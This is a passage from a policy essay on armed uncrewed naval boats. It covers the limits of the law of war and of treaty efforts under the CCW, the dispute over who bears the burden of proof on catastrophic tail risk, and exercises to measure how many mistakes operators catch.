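Existing law is not a sufficient answer to the argument from tail risk. The law of war prohibits deliberate attacks on civilians and requires precautions, but it sets no limit on how often a fleet may make an honest mistake. CNA cites an early study in which self-driving cars crashed five times as often as ordinary cars although they were never at fault, and concludes that following the law is necessary but not sufficient. A new treaty might not fill the gap either. Edwards (2026) reports in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* that Volker Türk, the UN's human rights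 chief, wants to prohibit weapons that people cannot adequately understand, predict or control. Under his proposal, as under the Red Cross's, someone would still have to decide how much predictability is adequate.

Supporters of a treaty could try to start negotiations without consensus. According to Stop Killer Robots, a majority of members can call a negotiating conference under the CCW's rules. But a treaty does not bind states that stay out of it, and the states that opposed talks include some of the most likely to build armed autonomous boats. The 1907 rules on mines had the same weakness after Russia declined to join.

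### Where the sides really differ

Planners and critics agree more than they appear to. Danzig expects accidents, Amodei thinks autonomous weapons may one day be necessary, and few people want sailors to approve each shot of a gun that has five seconds to stop a missile. They mostly disagree about weapons that could attack ships after losing contact with their operators.

The biggest disagreement here is over who has the burden of proof. Many planners would approve a weapon unless someone shows that a catastrophe is likely enough to matter, while critics would reject it unless someone shows that a catastrophe is rare enough. When honest estimates range from a thousandth of the break-even probability to hundreds of times that probability, neither side can prove its case, so the decision goes against whichever side has the burden of proof.

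They also compare the weapon with different things. A boat can look safe compared with a tired crew that makes frequent mistakes, but reckless compared with the same boat with an operator and two missiles. A navy could narrow this disagreement with an exercise in which it jams the links, plants false targets, and counts how many mistakes its operators catch and how many real attackers its boats miss.

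No exercise could show whether armed uncrewed fleets make war less likely. Planners who trust deterrence and critics who fear a race to shoot first are making opposite guesses about how rival governments will behave, and those guesses can outweigh everything engineers measure. Even perfect measurements would not settle the matter for people who think a machine should never decide to kill a person.
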